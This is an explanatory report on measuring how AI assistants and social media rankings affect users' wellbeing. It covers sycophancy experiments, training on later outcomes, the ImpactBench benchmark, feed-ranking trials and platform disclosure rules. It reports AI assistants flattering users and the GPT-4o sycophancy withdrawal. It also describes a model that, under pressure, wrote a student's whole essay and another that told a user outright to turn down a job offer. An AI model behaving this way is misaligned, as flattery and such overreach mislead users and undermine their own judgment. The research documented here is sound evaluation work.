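This concentration makes averages misleading. Suppose an assistant lowers wellbeing by 0.5 SD in 1% of its users and has no effect on the rest. The average falls by only 0.005 SD, and by the earlier sample-size formula, a company would need about 628,000 people in each group to detect it. If the company could identify the affected users in advance and test only them, it would need 63 people per group.

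The other study was a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. The researchers assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice of subject. The more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes. Personal conversations went with more loneliness but less emotional dependence on the chatbot, at moderate levels of use. Impersonal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users.

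People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day also fared worse, but this may be because people who were already struggling talked to it more. These results are too mixed to support a simple metric such as "fewer emotional conversations". A company that adopted such a metric might reduce loneliness but increase dependence.

### When flattering advice still improves decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that, across a wide range of decisions, sycophantic advice did not simply push people further in the direction they already favoured. Their 1,500 participants each did ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or deciding how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to one of two AI assistants for a few minutes. One assistant imitated ordinary consumer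 products, and the other had instructions to make people feel confident about their leaning.

The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, with about 62% of its arguments supporting what the participant already favoured. Yet it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 SD closer together. For example, if people leaning towards a large investment would have put in $70 on average, and those leaning towards a small one $30, with a standard deviation of $25, the gap would shrink from $40 to about $34.50. The researchers asked 249 experts to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

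Talking to the ordinary assistant also made people 0.12 SD more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. On matters of taste, a smaller gap is not obviously an improvement, since someone who wants to give half her money to a stranger is not making a mistake. People became more confident in both kinds of task, even where nobody could check whether their confidence was justified.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users expect some flattery and allow for it. If an assistant always overstates the merits of your plan by 10 points and you have learned to subtract 10, you lose nothing. But if a new version overstates them by 25 and you still subtract 10, you are 15 points too optimistic. This would explain why the ordinary assistant helped frequent AI users more than others, and why, with the more sycophantic one, people's decisions were no longer detectably closer together than when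 they decided alone.

Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to conflict with Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, in which 54.6% of participants preferred the sycophantic assistant. The results may differ because participants wanted different things. Someone estimating a tax bill needs information, while someone describing a quarrel with her sister may mainly want sympathy. People may also like the flattery assistants already provide without wanting more. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models with the same opening messages and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

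Approval therefore seems to be a good enough metric when an assistant mostly supplies facts and arguments that the user lacks. The evidence against it is strongest for personal conflicts, where the user supplies all the facts and the other party is not there to object.

### Training on what happens later

Anderson and colleagues, whose opt-in wellbeing mode came up in the discussion of paternalism, want developers to train it on later outcomes such as regret. The main technical obstacle is *credit assignment*, working out which of many actions caused a much later result.

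Suppose Nina, the bus driver, likes a man who rarely answers her messages. Over three months she has 40 conversations about him with an assistant, which gives 20 answers in each. At the end she says she regrets waiting so long. That is one outcome for 800 answers, and her regret also depended on the man, her friends and her work. If all 800 answers together explained 4% of the differences in regret between people, and each contributed equally, one answer would explain 0.005%. Detecting a contribution that small would take data from about 157,000 people. In those three months, Nina could have pressed thumbs-up 800 times. Anderson and colleagues argue that training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, so approval comes to stand in for wellbeing.

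They propose three kinds of training signal, which differ greatly in cost.

*Markers in single answers* take the least work to measure. Software scores each answer for qualities that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping users tolerate uncertainty, inviting them to consider another person's view, and sympathizing without endorsing their version of events. "They're probably just busy" would score badly as an answer to Nina because it tries to settle a question that nobody can answer yet. But researchers still have to show that these markers predict better outcomes for users. An assistant could also learn to add "How might he see it?" to every answer, which would raise its score without helping anyone.

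*Models that predict a conversation's outcome* cost more. The developer collects past conversations with known outcomes and trains a model to estimate, from the conversation so far, how it will turn out. Each answer then earns the change in that estimate:

reward for an answer = V(after the answer) − V(before the answer)

Here V is the predicted chance that Nina will later be glad of the conversation. If V starts at 0.50, rises to 0.62 when the assistant asks what she would tell a friend, and falls to 0.55 when it reassures her, the two replies earn +0.12 and −0.07. The rewards add up to 0.05, the total change in V, so the assistant can't gain by raising the estimate and lowering it again. If developers add these rewards, in the right mathematical form, to the reward for a real final outcome, the assistant learns faster and the best behaviour stays the same, but someone still has to choose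 that outcome. If V replaces the real outcome, it becomes another proxy that training can over-optimise.

*Comparisons of whole conversations* need the most data. The developer trains the assistant to favour conversations that led to less regret or more clarity, rather than asking which of two answers someone prefers. This avoids having to work out how much each answer contributed to the outcome. But Nina can't live through the same three months twice, so the developer has to compare her outcome with those of other people in different situations. It would take a great many people to average out those differences.

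Anderson and colleagues would combine such signals with separate targets for truthfulness and helpfulness, and set limits on failures such as manipulation. The weights would depend on the role the user picks for the assistant: a "concierge" that does what she asks, a "collaborator" that thinks with her, or a "coach" that challenges her.

One objection is that nobody can measure these outcomes well enough. Follow-up surveys miss the people who don't answer, and a measure that works for career advice may not work for conversations about grief. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult but reply, much as Stray does about feeds, that developers already train on engagement and approval without checking the long-run effects. Their more cautious suggestion is to evaluate assistants with follow-ups first, then train on them if they prove valid. This looks feasible, since about 95%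 of Luettgau and colleagues' participants came back after two to three weeks, but they belonged to a paid research panel and ordinary users would be harder to reach.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. To learn whether advice about a marriage worked, a company has to ask about the marriage, which would give it a reason to collect as much data as it could. Anderson and colleagues want data collection to be voluntary and minimal. But minimal data is the least useful for credit assignment, so a company that collected so little would probably have to rely on small evaluation studies and easily measured markers.

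Others would change only the product, not the training, for example by adding reminders to take a break. Anderson and colleagues answer that the behavior of a model trained for approval will keep counteracting such features. The GPT-4o case partly supports them, since OpenAI used new instructions as a stopgap and then replaced the model. Any opt-in mode also still has the weakness that even people who find the coach may prefer a sycophantic assistant, as most did in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment.

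### Scoring models on simulated conversations

A quicker way to evaluate an assistant is to leave out the users. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, had AI models play the users instead. Their method has five steps:

1. Experts submit behaviours that they think help or harm people, and the researchers add others from existing tests. The current set has 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Of these, 460 describe good behaviour, such as encouraging human friendships, and 349 describe bad behaviour, such as excessive flattery.
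2. An AI model writes three scenarios for each metric, each with a teenage and an adult version.
3. A second model plays the user for up to six turns and tries to provoke a failure, for example by becoming impatient.
4. A third model reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred.
5. The assistant passes if a good behaviour is present or a bad one is absent.

With ten assistants, this makes 809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 conversations. The assistants showed the good behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the bad behaviour in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided the bad behaviour 16.3% of the time. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked for a thesis statement and an outline. Claude Sonnet 5 first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in".

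To check the AI judge, 19 outside experts reviewed conversations for 18 of the metrics. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases. The statistic κ (kappa) corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If chance alone gives 50% agreement, then κ = (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.667, or two-thirds of the possible improvement on chance. This is respectable, but on four metrics that several experts rated, pairs of experts gave the same verdict only 44% to 73% of the time. A better judge would not help much on those metrics, because people have not agreed on what counts as a pass.

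The rankings also depend on how the researchers weight the metrics. These are the five assistants that were best at avoiding bad behaviour:

| Assistant | Pass rate if every conversation counts equally | Pass rate if every source benchmark counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
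| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% (5th) | 55.9% (5th) |

Luna and Sonnet 5 swap places between the two methods, although the conversations are the same. One source, a Stanford list of harms, supplies 109 of the 349 metrics for bad behaviour, so it has 31% of the weight under the first method and 4% under the second. Neither method is obviously right, since the number of metrics in a list depends on how finely the list divides its subject. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues recommend looking at the separate results, which can differ sharply from the total. For example, GLM-5.2 came ninth of ten for good behaviour overall but first on a test of support for creativity.

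The older Flourishing AI Benchmark covers seven dimensions of a good life, with factual questions and open-ended ones that a grader scores against written criteria. It tests only the answer to a single message, so it is cheaper to run and doesn't need a convincing simulated user. But it can miss failures that develop during a conversation. In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user asked for help weighing up a job offer. GPT-5.6 Terra first gave a sensible way to compare the options, and a single-message test would have scored only that answer. When the user grew frustrated, the model replied, "Turn down this offer."

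Both benchmarks measure what assistants do, not what happens to people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their metrics "behavioral proxies". The simulated users try to provoke failures, so the failure rates don't measure how often assistants misbehave in ordinary use. All ten assistants failed every test of seven metrics about intruding on a user's planning. The researchers think a fault in the scoring may be part of the reason.

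Trials with real people show that an assistant's behaviour can look safe without leading to good outcomes. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, reviewers found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages, and software blocked those messages, but the advice people received made them no happier than a chat about hobbies did. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, impersonal conversations contained less emotional language than personal ones but tended to increase dependence. A benchmark that penalised emotional language would have rated the impersonal conversations as safer.

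ImpactBench is still useful for finding faults, because a developer can run it before release and read the conversations behind each score. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also suggest that developers use the failures it finds to train their models. Developers who did so would need held-out tests to judge the result.

### What developers measure themselves

OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch checks, and that it would treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". Measuring long-term satisfaction should detect advice that people come to resent, but it would not detect the effect that Ibrahim and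 colleagues found, because their participants remained satisfied with the sycophantic assistant and became less satisfied with other people.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, studied real requests for personal guidance in a 2026 analysis of tens of thousands of conversations, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues. The analysis showed that sycophancy was most common in relationship advice and that users can push the assistant into agreeing with them. A developer can use these findings to decide where to test most carefully, but can rarely tell from conversation logs whether a couple stayed together or whether either partner was glad about the outcome.

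In the trial with MIT, participants reported their loneliness over four weeks, but the trial was a research project, not a condition for releasing a model. Of the regular launch checks OpenAI described in 2025, only the A/B test involved ordinary users, and it recorded which answers they liked and how they used the product.

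## Testing whether a better score means better lives

OpenAI's A/B test counted clicks on the thumbs-up button, so it could show that people liked the new GPT-4o but not that they were better off with it. To learn whether a proxy is a good substitute for an outcome, a company has to alter the system for a random group of users in a way that changes the proxy, then check whether the outcome changes too.

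Suppose the owners of the imaginary app notice that users who exchange more replies with friends are less lonely. Replies might reduce loneliness, or people with close friends might simply get more replies. To find out, the owners pick half of their users at random and raise the weight on replies in those users' feeds. After six months, this half exchanges two more replies a week than the other half and scores 0.04 standard deviations (SD) lower on the loneliness questionnaire. Dividing one difference by the other gives an exchange rate between the proxy and the outcome:

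change in outcome / change in proxy = −0.04 SD / 2 replies = −0.02 SD per weekly reply

Because the two halves were chosen at random, they were alike at the start, so apart from chance, the new ranking must have caused both differences. As with a surrogate, the exchange rate is right only if the ranking affects loneliness only through replies. But if replies had risen and loneliness had not fallen, the owners would know that raising replies in this way doesn't reduce loneliness, however closely the two are correlated.

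### Holdouts and registered outcomes

To measure long-run effects, companies use a *holdout experiment*, in which they launch a change for nearly everyone but withhold it from a small random group for months or years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a group of users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed from 2016. A 2022 paper found that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day. A holdout can pick up effects that build slowly, and the same group can be held back from a whole year of launches. But engineers have to keep the old version running, and people in the group miss any real improvements.

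Holdouts and other tests can mislead if the analyst picks the outcome after the test has run. If a new feed has no effect and a team checks ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, the team has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Careful researchers therefore publish a list of the outcomes they will measure, and how they will analyse them, before the experiment starts. Readers can then see any departure from the plan.

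### Five rankings on three platforms

Outsiders can't withhold a company's launch, but they can reorder volunteers' feeds with a browser extension. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used one to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They chose three through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. To find enough desktop users, they contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000. Of the 9,386 people in the final sample, 2,729 kept the platforms' normal ranking, and between 1,300 and 1,450 were assigned to each alternative.

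The table gives the effects in standard deviations. An asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level. A minus sign means an improvement for polarisation but a decline for experience and wellbeing.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation | Reported experience | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
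| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and the like | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that an AI model expected both parties' supporters to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
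| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

The polarisation index compares how warmly people feel about each party's supporters, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and how comfortable they are having friends from each party. The gap in warmth shrank by about 1.5 degrees from an average of 40. American polarisation has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so this would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. Participants seem to have become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. A company that targeted this index could therefore improve its score partly by making people think less of their own side.

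The evidence that people had a worse time is stronger than the evidence that they became less polarised. If there were no real effect, a change in polarisation this large would occur by chance about one time in forty, which is not very rare when a study has ten registered outcomes. For the experience index, the chance is less than one in 300. That index covers whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on the platform, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge organisers' summary, suggests that people had a worse time because the organisers had not tested the rankings on users enough, or because news about the other side is "kind of a downer". Stray and colleagues also suspect that people missed the posts that the software replaced.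 This seems less likely, because Diverse Approval replaced posts too and had almost no effect on experience.

Time use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The paper presents these as averages across all five rankings. However, its supplement has almost identical figures for the two bridging rankings alone, and the five separate estimates for X average only about +0.13. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute. The effects were evidently small and differed between platforms. Still, the increases on X are a reason to doubt that a platform's existing ranking holds people's attention as well as any ranking could.

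Add News also failed a simple version of the proxy test. It put more news into people's feeds, up to 15% of their posts, but they did no better at telling true headlines from false ones. This suggests that the amount of news in a feed, though easy to count, is a poor proxy for how well informed the reader is.

### What the null result on wellbeing rules out

Stray and colleagues measured wellbeing with the WHO-5, the five-question index that includes an item about waking up fresh and rested. The combined effect was −0.003 SD with a standard error of 0.019, which gives a 95% interval from −0.040 to +0.034 SD.

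This null result is fairly informative because it is hard to reconcile with an average gain or loss as large as the 0.06 or 0.09 SD that people gained from quitting Facebook in the experiments by Allcott and colleagues. An effect of 0.02 SD in either direction is still possible. The individual rankings have wider intervals. For Add News, the interval runs from about −0.07 to +0.04, so that ranking could have lowered wellbeing by as much as quitting Facebook before the 2020 election raised it.

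The interval also covers only the effect of what the extension changed. Participants averaged about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms while the extension could reorder their feeds, although half of them said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. If the extension altered a fifth of what someone saw, and effects grow in proportion, the interval for altering everything would be five times as wide, from −0.20 to +0.17. That range would include effects larger than that of quitting Facebook.

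### Ten days on X and three months on Facebook

A more targeted change can have a clear effect sooner. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to run two ten-day experiments on X with 1,256 people, whose feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. An AI model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence, and marked posts that contained at least four. One experiment moved marked posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. The other added more of them, which raised exposure by 23%.

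People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Both intervals come close to zero, but the two results support each other. A flaw such as irritation with a slow extension might make everyone colder, but it would not move the two groups in opposite directions.

The results for emotions depended on when the researchers asked. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5 points lower out of 100 and their sadness 4 points lower, and people who saw more of them rated both higher by similar amounts. A survey after the experiment, which asked about the previous week, found no significant effect. A company that used only one type of survey could miss the immediate effect or mistake it for a lasting one.

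The studies that academics ran with Meta around the 2020 election found no effect on polarisation. They tested a chronological feed, fewer reshared posts, fewer posts from like-minded sources and no political advertisements. Some of these changes were drastic, so the null results are not simply due to feeds that barely changed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the chronological feed cut the time people spent and raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

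The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team thinks the results differ because the experiments changed different things. Meta's versions changed when posts appeared or whom they came from, while the later experiments selected posts by their content. Piccardi and colleagues make a similar argument. This explanation is plausible, but researchers proposed it after seeing the results. Testing both kinds of change on the same users would provide stronger evidence.

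Industry experience is closer to the null results. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes can change how often people report experiences such as harassment, but rarely affect satisfaction, wellbeing or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect. Facebook's comparison of users with and without its "meaningful social interactions" ranking fits this pattern.

### Hiding toxic posts

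Platforms commonly moderate toxic posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested whether seeing fewer of them is good for people, using a browser extension on Facebook, X and Reddit. Google's Perspective classifier scored each text by estimating what share of readers would call it rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a discussion. For a random 60% of participants, the extension hid posts and comments that scored above a third. The other 40% formed two control groups. The extension hid nothing for one group and hid roughly as many posts at random for the other.

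The filter cut toxic content, the proxy, from 7.75% of what people saw to 0.05%. But after six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression among the 664 people in the main analysis were 0.15 SD higher with the filter than without it (95% interval 0.05 to 0.25), the opposite of the expected benefit. That is about 0.7 points on the 21-point anxiety scale and 0.9 on the 24-point depression scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12 percentage points relative to the control groups. Twelve weeks after the start, symptoms were still 0.13 SD higher, though fewer people answered.

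Hiding random posts had no detectable effect on symptoms (the estimate was a decrease of 0.08 SD). So the harm apparently came from losing the toxic posts in particular, not from seeing fewer posts or from a faulty extension. At the exchange rate above, removing toxic content amounting to 10% of the feed would raise symptoms by about 0.19 SD.

Why would anyone miss being shouted at? Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think that toxic posts carry social information. A neighbour's furious comment about a bus lane is unpleasant, but it shows that the neighbour is there and cares about the bus lane. They support this with several findings:

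- Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, the largest effect on any of the possible causes they measured. Anger, fear of missing out and beliefs about discrimination hardly changed.
- The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from ordinary individuals rather than from public figures and organisations. It was about 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for X, but close to zero for Reddit, where people gather around topics rather than friends.
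- It was 0.19 SD for Democrats and 0.16 for Republicans, but only 0.03 for independents. Most of the toxic political posts that clearly took a side took the reader's own, so the filter was often removing angry allies.

People also rated themselves less favourably compared with others, perhaps because they no longer saw anyone behaving worse. That result is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

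The explanation is much less certain than the effect on symptoms. The researchers added the loneliness questions after seeing the first wave of results, and they left out one of the scale's three questions by mistake. The figure of 0.34 comes from only 171 people in the second wave, and combining it with the first wave's answers at twelve weeks gives 0.21. People chose their own platforms and parties, so the groups being compared may differ in other ways. Politics also can't explain much of what happened on Facebook, where only about 9% of the toxic posts were political.

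The main effect also calls for some caution. The study enrolled 1,394 people instead of the planned 2,578, and about half of them did not complete the six-week survey, although people with the filter were no more likely to drop out. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the ranking that moved toxic posts down had no visible effect on wellbeing, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.06 SD. That ranking did not hide toxic posts, and it also promoted constructive ones. The challenge also used a questionnaire about feeling well rather than about symptoms. These differences might explain the conflicting results, and the claim that reducing toxicity does substantial harm depends on their doing so.

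Neither experiment found that less toxicity made people feel better, although a company assumes this when it uses toxicity as a proxy for wellbeing. The proxy is convenient because software can score every post. A team that used Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' filter to meet its target would have recorded a 99% fall in toxicity while its users became more anxious. There are still good reasons to remove abuse, since the study did not measure how abuse affects its targets or violence offline. The researchers do not want platforms to give up moderation, and suggest putting a warning on toxic posts instead of hiding them, or treating posts from friends more leniently than posts from public figures. A company that removes abuse to protect its targets should judge the policy by what happens to them, and measure other users' wellbeing separately.

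### What tests on individual users miss

All of these experiments compare users on the same platform, and those users affect one another. Suppose a new feed makes a person 0.10 SD less lonely by itself, and another 0.06 SD less lonely once all her friends have it, because they write to her more. If a random half of users get the feed, everyone has about half of her friends on it, so both groups become 0.03 SD less lonely through their friends. The test would show a difference of 0.10 SD, but a full launch would reduce loneliness by 0.16 SD.

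The test can also overstate the benefit. People with the new feed may write more to friends who have little spare time, and those friends may answer them instead of people with the old feed. The test would then show a benefit that disappears when everybody has the new feed and competes for the same replies.

These experiments also don't measure how creators would respond, since a politician has no reason to change her posts for a few thousand volunteers. Stray and colleagues expect larger reductions in polarisation if a platform adopted their rankings, because creators would adapt, less polarised people would share less polarising material, and the rankings would also apply on phones. The last two reasons are fairly convincing. Creators might become more constructive, but they might also learn to write outraged posts that a classifier mislabels as compassionate.

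Comparing whole towns instead of individuals reduces these problems but makes the results much less precise, because people in a town tend to change together. If differences between towns make up 1% of the variation in loneliness, an experiment on forty towns with millions of users is only about as precise as one that randomises 4,000 people individually (40 ÷ 0.01).

### How to read null and perverse results

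A null result is informative only if people experienced the change being tested, so the first thing to check is how far the proxy moved. If a new ranking raised replies by only 1%, finding no change in loneliness is no evidence about whether replies affect loneliness.

Readers should next compare the interval around the estimated effect with an effect size chosen in advance. On a life satisfaction scale with an SD of 1.5 points, even an effect of 0.02 SD is equivalent to one person in 33 moving by a point, or about 30 million people on a platform with a billion users. A company that would care about an effect of that size can't treat the Prosocial Ranking Challenge as proof that rankings don't matter.

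The interval should limit claims of benefit and harm equally. If it excludes effects larger than 0.04 SD in either direction, neither a company's claim that its ranking greatly improves wellbeing nor its critics' claim that the ranking did large average harm to the people in the test is justified.

A perverse result, in which the proxy improves and the outcome gets worse, is more credible if the researchers registered the outcome in advance and had a control group like the one with randomly hidden posts. The toxicity study meets both conditions for symptoms, but not for loneliness. Even so, the true effect is probably smaller than the first estimate. In a study with a standard error of 0.05 SD, an estimate is significant only if it is above about 0.10. If the true harm were 0.05, the significant estimates from studies of that size would average about 0.12.

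That is a reason to repeat the experiment, but companies should also repeat experiments that surprise them with good results. A team that repeats only the experiments whose results it dislikes will eventually get the result it wants by chance.

The repeat study should also test the explanation. If people miss toxic posts because of who wrote them, hiding only those from friends should cause most of the harm, and hiding only those from strangers and public figures should cause little. Until someone has tried this, it is sensible to stop counting low toxicity as evidence of wellbeing, but not to show lonely people more toxic posts.

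## Publishing metrics so that outsiders can check

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team had to recruit thousands of volunteers to test alternative feeds. Platforms can run the same kind of test on their own users at any time, but they seldom publish the results. Outsiders know that Facebook's 2018 ranking made no measurable difference to wellbeing only because someone leaked the survey.

Publishing a metric can serve several purposes, and a number that serves one may be useless for another. The owners of the imaginary app could publish their ranking formula to show what the app is built to maximise. Outsiders would also need to see the targets the owners set for their engineers, who can change the app's behaviour without changing the formula.

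The owners could instead publish loneliness scores to show how the app affects people. An average score means little without a baseline, such as the average score of similar people who did not get the latest changes. Outsiders also need someone independent to check whom the company surveyed and which results it left out.

A published number could give a parent grounds to delete an app, or a regulator grounds to fine its owners. The number must be reliable, and it must also carry a consequence, for example by showing that the company has broken a legal duty. X published its ranking code, but the code doesn't oblige anyone to act.

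### The Knight-Georgetown proposals

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, brought together 16 experts, including Stray, to work out what platforms should disclose. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, ask for four things:

- **Input data.** Platforms would list every source of information that the ranking uses, including other products. YouTube would have to say whether it uses people's Google searches.
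- **Weights.** They would list everything that the formula counts and roughly how much each item matters.
- **Measures of long-term value.** They would say how they judge whether people benefit over time, and calculate each measure separately for groups such as the heaviest 1% of users.
- **Team metrics.** They would publish the numbers by which they judge the teams that build the ranking.

The last item may be the most revealing. A large platform tracks hundreds or thousands of metrics, and publishing all of them would not show which ones matter. But companies typically give each team an objective and a few "key results", and may tie pay to them. If the owners of the imaginary app talk about friendship while the feed team earns its bonus for minutes watched, outsiders should treat the bonus as better evidence of the company's goal. A company could also publish team metrics that differ from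 the ones it uses, so Moehring and colleagues want an independent auditor to check them.

The weakest item is the measure of long-term value. Moehring and colleagues define this value as what users want on reflection, but they let each platform decide how to measure it and mention daily use as one possibility. A video app could comply by publishing how many people come back every day, and Nina's late nights would then count as a success. They kept the requirement loose because the First Amendment limits how far American governments can dictate what companies say. They go further for other countries, where they would require platforms to measure and publish the harm their rankings do to groups at risk.

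They also suggest that public authorities survey users of all platforms with the same questions, which requires no help from the company. Regulators in the United Kingdom and Australia already do this.

### What a list of weights reveals

Suppose that the imaginary app discloses these invented figures:

| Prediction for each post | Raw weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
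| Minutes watched | 0.2 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Chance of a reply to a friend | 10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Chance of a like | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Chance of a "worth my time" answer | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Someone who saw only the raw weights would think that the app ranks posts mainly by replies to friends and hardly at all by watch time. The owners could strengthen that impression by measuring watch time in seconds instead of minutes, which would lower its raw weight from 0.2 to 0.0033 without changing the order of the posts.

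Moehring and colleagues therefore want platforms to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its signal. Switching from minutes to seconds makes the standard deviation of watching time 60 times larger and its weight 60 times smaller, so the result is 0.60 either way. An outsider could infer that an ordinary difference in watching time changes a post's score twice as much as an ordinary difference in the chance of a reply, and six times as much as one in the survey prediction. That would be good evidence against a claim that the app puts friendship first.

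Platforms would publish only the quartile of each result, partly because they may claim that exact weights are trade secrets. The owners could then cut the survey weight by 90% without changing the published list, since that weight was already in the bottom quartile.

A platform could also replace minutes watched with three predictions: that someone will watch for ten seconds, watch half the video, and watch to the end. If each had a standardised weight of 0.20, the feed would stay much the same, because the three mostly rise and fall together. But replies to friends, at 0.30, would now top the list of weights. To notice this, an outsider would need to know how strongly the signals correlate, which the proposal doesn't require platforms to publish.

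Even exact weights would not show how accurate the predictions are, or whether anyone is less lonely. Two apps with identical formulas could have opposite effects if one app's users mostly follow friends and the other's mostly follow celebrities. When Moehring and colleagues wrote, only TikTok and Snap had disclosed anything about their weights, and both said that engagement counted most. X has since published exact numbers, so a large platform can evidently operate without keeping its weights secret.

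### Publishing the results of holdouts

Moehring and colleagues would require every platform to run holdout experiments to show how rankings affect people. Each year, the platform would freeze the product for a random group of users for at least 12 months, then publish how that group compares with everyone else. It would report how many people still use the platform after one, six and 12 months, what they say about their experience, and measures of harm or benefit such as wellbeing. The experiment would include extra people from groups at particular risk, such as minors and the heaviest users, so that effects on them are not lost in an average.

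The company would have to reveal whether a year of changes left people better or worse off, but not what the changes were. An auditor would inspect both versions, because a company could make its new feed look good by neglecting the old one. If engineers stop retraining the frozen version's models, for example, its recommendations get steadily worse.

Outsiders would learn much more from this proposal than from a list of weights, but a holdout compares this year's product only with last year's. If the app was already keeping Nina awake and still does, the difference is zero. Annual publication would help, since small changes add up. Five years of −0.02 SD would total about −0.10 SD, a loss slightly larger than what people gained by quitting Facebook for four weeks in 2018. Changes made purely to prevent immediate harm, such as better detection of suicide risk, would rightly go to both groups,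 so the published difference would leave out some of a company's best work.

### What European law makes platforms publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already makes much of this compulsory in principle. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Every year these companies must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and explain what they are doing about them. They must pay for an independent audit and publish the results. They must also give data to regulators and to researchers whom regulators have approved. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

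So the law provides for access, an independent check and a consequence. It lacks a baseline, because it does not say what companies should measure or what they should compare it with. Nineteen services published their first reports in late 2024, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that most were vague about the data, metrics and methods behind their conclusions. The second round was little better. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which looked at risks to elections and public debate, calls for measurable indicators that would let outsiders check whether a company's remedies work.

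ECNL (2026), a European civil liberties group, found that after three years the reports were better structured, but their content had not meaningfully improved. Each was more than 100 pages long but left unanswered some of the central questions about a platform's effects on fundamental rights.

Platforms mostly count their own activity. The DSA requires them to file a record of each moderation decision in a public database and to publish regular totals, so outsiders can find out how many posts a company removed and on what grounds. But if removals double, outsiders can't tell from the total whether there was twice as much abuse or the software became twice as good at finding it.

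The Commission has begun to act on gaps in the evidence. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed how its design might encourage compulsive use. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded indicators such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok already had both numbers. If a law named such indicators in advance, regulators would not have to argue about them afterwards. ECNL wants the Commission to specify what platforms must disclose.

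Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to apply for non-public data, which can in principle include the results of a platform's experiments. Those results could provide the missing baseline. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* warns that platforms may still restrict access and that many organisations lack the skills to analyse the data.

### American disclosure laws

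American states have been active but less successful. Moehring and colleagues counted more than 75 bills about social media algorithms introduced in 35 states in 2023 and 2024. More than a dozen became law, and companies challenged many of those laws in court.

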